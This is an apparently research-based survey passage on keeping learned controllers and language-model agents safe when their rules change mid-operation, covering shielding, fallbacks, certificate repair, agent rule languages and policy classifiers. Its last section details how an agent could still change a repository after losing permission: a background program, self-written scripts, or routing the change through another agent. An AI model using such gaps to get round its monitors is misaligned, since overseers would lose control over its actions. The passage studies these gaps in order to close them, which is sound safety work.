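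An expiry date on a tightened rule limits the harm if the change was forged or mistaken, because the system returns to the earlier, already certified rule when the date passes. If a real danger lasts longer than expected, the issuer has to renew the tighter rule before it expires.

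## What should the system do when the check fails or cannot decide?

Once a new rule is in force, the verifier may be unable to prove that the policy obeys it. The policy may break the rule, the bounds may be too loose to tell, or the verifier may have run out of time. These problems call for different responses, so the system needs to distinguish them.

A single simulated run can reveal a violation and takes far less computation than a reachable set. Suppose the wall at 0.35 appears when the point on the line is at 1.0, and a simulation of the policy reaches 0.25, past the wall, in two steps. If the model is right, this proves a violation, and a tighter verifier could not change that result. If the bounds touch the wall but no simulated run does, the policy may or may not be safe, since the simulations may have missed a run that hits the wall.

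| Result | What the system knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated run breaks the rule | The policy is unsafe from here | Switch to a fallback controller, then change the policy |
| The bounds touch the unsafe set, but no simulated run does | Nothing definite | Split the query or use tighter bounds |
| The check doesn't finish | Nothing definite | Slow down and check a shorter horizon |

Shortening the horizon without slowing down is dangerous because the check could pass and still leave too little time to brake. A vehicle at 10 metres per second that needs 2 seconds to stop must look 2.2 seconds ahead if it checks every 0.1 seconds, so a 1.2-second horizon is too short. At 5 metres per second the vehicle stops in 1 second, and a 1.2-second horizon is enough.

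In all three cases, the fallback has to start before the time budget runs out. After a loose bound or a timeout, the verifier can keep working while the fallback is in control, and return control to the policy if it finds a proof. After a real violation, the policy can resume only from a state where it obeys the rule, or after engineers change the policy.

### Simplex and shielding

A common way to organise the switch is the Simplex architecture, which has the same parts as SOTER: an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback and a decision module. It repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

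1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A decision module computes every state the system could reach before the fallback's next chance to take over.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from all of those states, the policy's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.
5. The policy gets control back when the system is well inside the region where the test passes.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop, and is 14 metres from a forbidden zone. The module decides every 0.1 seconds. If the policy holds its speed, the vehicle will be 13 metres away at the next decision and can still stop in time, so the policy may continue. When the vehicle is 10 metres away, another cycle would leave only 9 metres, so the fallback controller applies the brakes.

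Shielding usually works on one action at a time, like the value-function filter that held the point at 0.5. The shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the policy proposes a new action in the next cycle. But the terms overlap, and Yu and colleagues also use "shielding" for switching to a back-up policy.

Many shields choose the safe action closest to the policy's. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, apply the barrier certificate's condition to a value function h. Their filter picks the closest action that satisfies

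(rate of change of h) + γh ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. Suppose the point on the line moves continuously at speed u = −0.5x, the wall is at 0.35, h = x − 0.35 and γ = 1. The condition then becomes u ≥ −(x − 0.35). At 1.0, the policy's speed of −0.5 is within the limit of −0.65. At 0.6, the policy proposes −0.3, and the filter changes it to −0.25. The point slows down as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

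*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* argues that the closest safe action isn't necessarily a good one for the task, and that finding any safe action can be slow when actions are continuous and there are several constraints.

### The fallback must obey the new rule too

The trusted controller in a Simplex design was usually judged safe under the old rule. After the rule changes, the controller must satisfy the new one from the system's current state, both while it moves the system to a fallback state and after the system gets there. This is easy to overlook because stopping seems safe under any rule.

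Suppose the stretch of road from 4 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle becomes an exit for ambulances, and no vehicle may stay there for more than 3 seconds. The policy holds its speed of 10 metres per second and crosses the 16 metres in 1.6 seconds, so it obeys the rule. An emergency stop would leave the vehicle 6 metres inside the exit, where it would stay. If the check timed out and triggered the stop, the system would cause a violation that the policy would have avoided.

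The system should check the fallback as soon as the rule changes, before it checks the policy. Checking the fallback is often easier because a simple controller has no neural network whose outputs must be bounded. For an emergency stop, the system must compute the path to the stopping point and test whether the vehicle may stay there. It can also store several fallbacks, such as stopping, pulling over and driving out of the area, and select one that passes.

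Sometimes no available action will pass the check. If the new rule forbids even entering the stretch of road, braking and driving on will both break it, and the vehicle may have no room to swerve. Whoever writes the rule should therefore specify which violation is least bad, for example by requiring vehicles that can't avoid the area to leave it by the shortest route.

A safe fallback can also prevent the system from finishing its task. In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a quadcopter had to reach a goal behind an obstacle while staying in space that its camera had shown to be free. A filter whose fixed fallback was to hover kept the quadcopter safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle. A filter with a value function that grew as the camera revealed more space guided it over the obstacle.

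### Regions that skip the shield

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* reduces the shield's work by certifying regions of inputs before deployment. The policy has two parts. A large network summarises the camera image and the instruction in at most 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the action from this summary and readings from safety sensors, such as 11 laser-measured distances. The verifier examines only the small network, and certifies a region of sensor readings and summaries only if that network obeys the rules throughout the region. The rules refer only to the sensor readings, so they are no harder to state or check when the large network misreads a scene.

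Each pair of percentages in the table gives the result without the shield, then with it. One version of the indoor task uses SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Analysis time | Successful runs | Runs with violations | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.09% |
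| Indoor, custom network | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% | 0.74% |

With SmolVLA, the shield replaced only about one action in ninety, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The share of replaced actions is therefore a poor indicator of how much a shield lowers the success rate.

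In 18 runs on a real wheeled robot, the shielded policy had no collisions, while the unshielded one collided in 27.8% of runs. Both succeeded in 61.1% of runs. With so few runs, however, a shield that failed in one run out of ten would still have a 15% chance of passing them all.

The certification is also statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume contains violations. But a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If it visits some of them 100 times as often as it would under a uniform distribution, the paper's bound on the violation rate rises from about 0.5% to about 50%.

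The experiments kept the rules fixed. What would happen to the certified regions after a change depends on the form of the rules, which is "when the sensor readings are in this range, never choose these actions":

- A new box on the floor changes nothing, provided the sensors detect it. The rule is about measured distances, and the box just produces shorter ones.
- A relaxed rule leaves every certified region valid, though the regions may now be smaller than necessary.
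- A new or stricter rule removes the certification only from inputs in the range that the rule covers. If the robot must now not drive forward when anything is within 0.8 metres, inputs with no reading below 0.8 can still skip the shield.

The shield would have to cover the affected inputs until a new analysis finished, which could take most of an hour. Some rules don't fit this form at all. The indoor robot's safety sensors measure distances but not its position, so engineers couldn't use them to express a rule such as "stay out of the north corner". They could express that rule for the outdoor robot, because its sensors give its position.

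### Updating a value function during a run

A shield that relies on a value function becomes unreliable when a new obstacle appears. Tonkens and colleagues correct the function while the robot keeps moving. They store its values on a grid and start from the old values, which saves time when most of them are still right. Wherever an old value exceeds the new safety margin, the program lowers it to that margin. It then updates the grid repeatedly, each time accounting for another tenth of a second of motion under the best control.

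In the braking robot example, the correction spreads over several updates. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared when an obstacle appears half a metre ahead. The program first lowers the value from 1 metre to 0.5. Even under full braking, the robot would be 0.31 metres from the obstacle after a tenth of a second and 0.14 after two tenths, and would hit it before three tenths. The value therefore stays positive for two updates, turns negative at the third and reaches the correct figure of −0.5 after ten.

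If the updates converge, the final function is safe, apart from grid errors. Before then, the basic version may wrongly classify more states as safe than it did at the start. Two cautious versions only let values decrease until the function converges, so the set of states wrongly classified as safe never grows. One of them, HJ-Patch, updates only the states near the edge of the safe region and is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, but it can't enlarge the region again when an obstacle disappears.

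These guarantees apply to the function and don't ensure that the robot is safe. Tonkens and colleagues point out that the robot may already be in a state the change has made unsafe. They suggest steering it towards the nearest state that still counts as safe, but this may come too late.

In ten hardware trials, a quadcopter using the method avoided a hidden obstacle every time, and the value function settled in under 2 seconds. A version that was not updated with the obstacle collided in all ten. In another test, a fan blew across a narrow passage, which changed the dynamics instead of the specification. The adaptive version got through in nine of ten trials, and the other version never did.

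The grid limited these tests to systems with up to four state variables. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card performed the updates, a motion-capture system located the robots, and the researchers simulated the obstacle sensors. The program typically updated two to five times a second, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 0.4 to 1 metre between updates.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

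When an obstacle is going to stay, Lv and colleagues repair the barrier certificate, and the policy if necessary, in a box around the obstacle. If the obstacle occupies positions 2 to 3, the default box runs from 0 to 5. Outside the box, the system keeps its old policy and its old certificate B. Inside, it uses a new certificate and sometimes a new policy. (Their certificates are at most zero on safe states and positive on unsafe ones, the reverse of the satellite's.)

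The repair can go through three stages:

1. **Certificate only.** The method takes an existing certificate, stretches or shrinks it to fit the box, and recalculates only the weights in its last layer. The certificate's conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can find suitable values if there are any.
2. **Certificate and policy.** If there are none, the program reports by how much the conditions fall short in total. The method adjusts the policy to reduce this shortfall, solves the linear program again, and repeats until the shortfall is zero or time runs out.
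3. **Local retraining.** If that fails too, the method trains a new policy and certificate inside the box.

The linear program can check the conditions only at a finite number of grid points, so it requires a margin at each one. For example, suppose a quantity must never be positive and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. If the quantity is at most −0.02 at every grid point, it can't be positive anywhere in between.

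The old and new certificates must also be compatible at the edge of the box. The method multiplies the new certificate by a positive number α, which doesn't change its sign, and checks that crossing the edge can't take the value above zero. In a simplified form of the test, the highest possible value after a crossing must be no greater than the lowest possible value before it. Suppose B is at least −0.8 just before the system enters the box, and the new certificate is at most −0.2 just after. Then α must be at least 4. If the new certificate is at least −0.3 just before the system leaves, and B is at most −1.5 just after, α can be at most 5. So any α from 4 to 5 works. If no value works, the method can't prove that the combined system is safe.

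Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated control tasks. The repair succeeded every time. The table gives the total times, including verification, for the first three obstacles.

| Task | First obstacle | Second obstacle | Third obstacle | Retraining from scratch for the first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
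| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s | No result in two hours |

Repair reportedly took tens of seconds on average and was 17.3 times faster than retraining. But retraining succeeded in only three cases, with speedups of 3.5, 22 and 26, so the average is little help in predicting the speedup on a new task. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

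The first repair was usually the slowest because the original certificate was a poor starting point. On the mountain car and the pendulum, repairs that started from that certificate timed out in the second stage for every obstacle listed, while repairs that started from an earlier local certificate needed only the first stage. Engineers might therefore save time by repairing the system for an invented obstacle before deployment, so a local certificate is ready when a real obstacle appears.

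The size of the box also affects whether a repair is possible and how long it takes. On the same two tasks, boxes at 60% of the default size left too little room for a repair. Boxes at 80% or 100% needed only the first stage, which took 8 to 15 seconds. At 140%, the method had to retrain locally, which took 403 seconds on the mountain car and 863 on the pendulum. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it if the repair fails.

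### When is a repair worth the time?

A repair is far too slow to replace a run-time check. The satellite monitor took less than 16 milliseconds on average, while the fastest repair in the table took 11 seconds, about 700 times as long. That is also about 27 times the 0.4-second time limit in the braking example. The system therefore needs a valid fallback to keep it safe while the repair runs.

Repair saves time overall if the system meets the same obstacle often enough. On B1 with one new obstacle, shielding took 270 seconds over 200 runs, or about 1.35 seconds per run, so a 68-second repair saves time after about 50 runs. On B2, repair saves time after about 100 runs with one obstacle and 180 with two. A mining vehicle that passes a rockfall several times a day would reach these numbers within weeks, but for a delivery robot that meets a parked van once, shielding would take less time.

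The proof covers runs that begin in the original starting set and follow the repaired policy throughout. If the obstacle appears while the system is inside the box, and the repair then changes the policy, the system may be in a state that the proof doesn't cover. It would be safer for the fallback to return the system to a covered state outside the box before the repaired policy starts.

The method also needs an accurate model and a known, fixed obstacle. Lv and colleagues leave out perception and model errors, but suggest enlarging the unsafe set if engineers know how large those errors can be. The method relies on a grid, so success on a pendulum doesn't show that it would work on a robot arm.

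### Retraining on recorded violations

Engineers without a model can still use the violations a monitor finds. Yu and colleagues run the policy many times, collect the states where it breaks the safety rule or one of the certificate's conditions, and retrain the policy and certificate on those states.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time. Retraining on states from 1,000 monitored runs raised this to as much as 99.13%. A monitor that ignored the certificate and recorded only states that were already unsafe collected more states, but retraining on them raised the figure only to 96.61%. The certificate seems to help by detecting danger before the drone enters the unsafe set.

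If it is safe 99.13% of the time, the drone would still spend about one second of a two-minute flight in the unsafe set. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that a repaired policy is correct, or even better than the original, although they never saw one get worse. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

The rule stayed the same in these experiments. After a change, engineers could give the monitor the new unsafe set and collect violations in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. But a policy that obeyed the old rule well might break the new one much more than 10% of the time, which is outside the range for which Yu and colleagues recommend the method.

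## How far does this apply to language-model agents whose rules change?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. Each call has a name and arguments, for example "transfer" with a recipient and an amount. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next call. An agent's owner may change its permissions at any point, including halfway through a task.

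### Why the control methods don't transfer

Reachability analysis needs a model of the dynamics, and nobody has one for an agent that edits files, browses the web and writes to people. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines an agent by its states, actions and observations, a function that turns each observation into a state, and a policy. It includes no function for how the world responds to an action, so a verifier can't compute a reachable set from this definition.

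Language models, with billions of parameters, are also far too large for bound propagation, which works for control policies with up to a few hundred neurons.

Many of the rules for language-model agents are written in ordinary language. "Don't share confidential information with outsiders" doesn't define a region that a program can test for overlap, because someone first has to decide what is confidential and who is an outsider.

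A program can quickly check an agent's proposed action before the tool runs. This resembles shielding, but it doesn't predict where the action will lead. Engineers can either write the rules as code or give the written rules to a second model that classifies each action.

### Rules written as code

A rule in AgentSpec, a small programming language for this purpose, has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider. The software can intervene before an action, after an observation and when the agent finishes.

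To change a rule, an engineer edits its text, which took 1.42 milliseconds to load. For an agent that writes code, evaluating the checks took 2.83 milliseconds on average, while a whole task took 25.4 seconds. For an agent that controls a robot arm, the checks took 1.11 milliseconds on average and a whole task took 9.82 seconds. But if the new rule needs a new check, such as whether someone is a family member, an engineer or a language model first has to write a function for it.

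Wang and colleagues gave the coding agent instructions that covered 25 kinds of risk. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In 58 of the programs that weren't flagged, the agent hadn't written the risky code. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless. The rules were written for the same 25 kinds of risk, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind.

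Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about critical configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where this would be unsafe, the model banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model turns a written request into formal conditions and a Python function that allows or denies actions. Before deployment, a program verifier proves that the function meets the conditions. At run time, a language model extracts the function's arguments, such as the user's role, from the agent's text, and the function returns a verdict.

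The proof covers only the function. The language model may have written the wrong conditions or may extract the wrong arguments. Miculicich and colleagues require users to validate the conditions for the first reason. On a test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made no errors. On a test of web-browsing rules, it caught at least 99% of violations, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were mistaken. In a separate test with attacks on the agent, the attack success rate had fallen to zero before the proof was added, so this test doesn't show how much the proof contributes.

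Changing a rule in VeriGuard means generating, testing and proving the function again. Miculicich and colleagues leave dynamic policy updates to future work.

Safety and task completion also depend on how the system responds once it detects a violation. When VeriGuard ended the task, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 62% of tasks, but 12% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the tool call and also asking for a new plan stopped almost every attack, and the agent still completed 63% of tasks.

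In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) verify the agent's whole plan before it calls any tool. If the system later blocks an action, the agent uses the verified plan to return to permitted steps. Across several benchmarks, Soteria's average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, with no violations of the specifications. Enforcement can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden write may silently corrupt a database, after which the agent can't complete the task correctly.

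Code is least reliable when a rule depends on purpose. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that the same command for retrieving a password from a server may be part of debugging or theft. A rule that matches the command will treat both alike.

### Classifiers that read the current policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about them in text, and then label the content. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model or writing a function.

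In OpenAI's internal test, the larger model labelled 46.3% of inputs correctly under every supplied policy, and the smaller model 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy must be higher, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, about 86% accuracy on each would give 46% overall. These tests used text content, not tool calls. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate.

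In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and recommends them where label quality matters more than speed. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed the smaller model against their own, which can decide for each policy whether to reason in text. The F1 score combines missed violations and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The scores are for policies that were not in AdaGuard's training data, and the times are averages over all the tests.

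| Model and setting | Time per example | F1 on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 8.1 s | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 22.1 s | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 63.0 s | 77.7 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.6 s | 86.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 7.5 s | 88.2 |

More reasoning didn't make gpt-oss-safeguard more accurate here, and other designs save time by not generating most of the text. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with ten internal vectors, which reduces the average time to 0.75 seconds. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-billion-parameter model that outputs a label directly. It takes about 58 milliseconds per classification, or about 240 milliseconds for a full review that also selects the relevant policy and decides whether the agent may act. It classified 93.7%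 of 7,033 test cases correctly.

These accuracy figures don't show whether a classifier will follow a rule that has just changed. Li and colleagues tested this by taking content that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". A general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in text. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules without changing their meaning lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

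Hu and colleagues tested Jev-Guard on 60 actions before and after editing rules about matters such as recipients and data storage. The edits changed the correct answer for 30 of the actions. Jev-Guard produces two separate outputs, which made opposite kinds of error. The first was right under both versions of the rules for all 30 unchanged cases but only 21 of the changed ones, while the second was right for all 30 changed cases but only 24 of the unchanged ones. When the limit for keeping data dropped from 90 days to 30, the first output still classified all six newly forbidden actions as compliant.

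A correct verdict has no effect unless the system acts on it. In Jev-Guard, the component that permits or blocks actions doesn't read the policy that operators edit, so an edit changes the verdict but not what the agent may do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their agent tests can't show a safety benefit, because the agent committed no detected violations even without a guard.

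A "safe" verdict from a classifier is therefore a prediction with an error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a system in commercial use allowed fewer than 2% of the requests it should have blocked and blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. At a 2% error rate with independent errors, an agent that made 50 forbidden attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two approaches by requiring both a sufficiently confident verdict from a model and coded checks of the tools' current state.

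### A permission withdrawn halfway through a task

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and has permission to write to a company's code repository. After 40 seconds, the owner withdraws this permission. An engineer has prepared an AgentSpec-style rule that triggers whenever the agent uses the command line, checks whether the command writes to the repository, and stops the agent if it does.

| Time | Event | Does the rule stop it? |
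|---|---|---|
| 10 s | The agent writes a release script in its own workspace | No, this is always permitted |
| 20 s | The agent sends a first change, which a build server will merge if it passes the tests | No, writing is still permitted |
| 30 s | The agent starts a one-minute program that sends its results to the repository at the end | No, writing is still permitted |
| 40 s | The owner withdraws permission | The rule takes effect |
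| 45 s | The agent proposes a command that writes to the repository | Yes |
| 50 s | In a run without the 45-second command, the agent proposes to run the release script, which writes to the repository | Only if the check examines the script |
| 70 s | The build server merges the first change | No, the agent isn't calling a tool |
| 90 s | The program started at 30 seconds sends its results | No, the agent made the call before the change |

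The rule takes only a few milliseconds to load and evaluate, so the gaps have little to do with speed. The owner wants to prevent changes to the repository, but the rule applies only to calls. A program that is already running or the build server can change the repository without another call.

If the owner also cancels the agent's password at the repository, the repository will reject the command at 45 seconds, the script at 50 and the program at 90, provided they all use that password. The build server has its own password, so the owner must cancel the merge separately.

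Stopping may leave the repository in a bad state. If the first change works only with a second one, merging it alone will break the software, and the agent can't undo it because that would also require writing to the repository. The fallback has to obey the new rule too, as with the vehicle that stopped in an ambulance exit. The owner could let the agent reverse its own changes or assign that job to someone else.

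The release script shows how permitted steps can combine to cause harm. The agent is allowed to write scripts in the workspace and to run scripts. A classifier might recognise the problem if its input included the script's contents. After the withdrawal, a coded rule could instead forbid the agent from running any script it has written that can reach the repository. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs a record of who wrote each script.

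The monitor in *ActGov* (2026) examines a finite set of records drawn from the history and the proposed call, rather than the full history. *ActGov* and similar systems have to choose these records in advance. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences of calls on existing benchmarks and found that the rules' value depended as much on what the trace recorded as on what the rule language could express.

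The agent might also send its change to a second agent that still has permission to write. Each agent would then make only permitted calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules that could cover this case because they can follow information from its origin through a chain of events, even from one agent to another.

### Is this the same requirement in another setting?

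Language-model agents arguably face the same requirement, because their rules can also change while a learned policy is in use, and the system needs a verdict under the new rule before the next action takes effect. The earlier requirements on a check also apply, including soundness and an explicit "cannot decide". Soteria comes closest to the control methods because its proof covers steps the agent hasn't taken yet. If a rule changed during the task, the system could check the rest of the plan again, much as a robot recomputes its reachable set.

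Time is usually less of a problem for agents than for vehicles, because an agent can often wait for a check to finish, while a vehicle keeps moving. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, reviewing a normal task took 1.33 seconds in total with Jev-Guard and 4.80 seconds with a language model as the judge. The slower review delayed the work but didn't bring the agent closer to a violation.

The word "verification" is open to objection here because neither coded rules nor classifiers prove anything about the policy. A coded rule can establish that one call doesn't match a forbidden pattern, and a classifier estimates whether the call breaks a written rule, but the agent may still propose something forbidden at the next step. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) identifies further differences from classical program monitoring: the checks themselves may be wrong, effects such as sent emails may be irreversible,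 and untrusted text may influence what the agent proposes. The paper uses "certified" only for enforcement that assumes the checks are right, or for a limit on average risk under stated statistical assumptions.

"Enforcement" is a more accurate word here than "verification", but enforcement can give a strong guarantee for some rules. If every write has to pass through the repository's server and the server rejects them all, the agent can't change the repository, whatever its model does. That guarantee would still hold if the model were replaced, whereas a proof about a particular policy would not. But a server that can only refuse requests can't make the agent finish its task or answer within two seconds. It also can't apply a rule about confidential information unless something first correctly identifies the confidential information.
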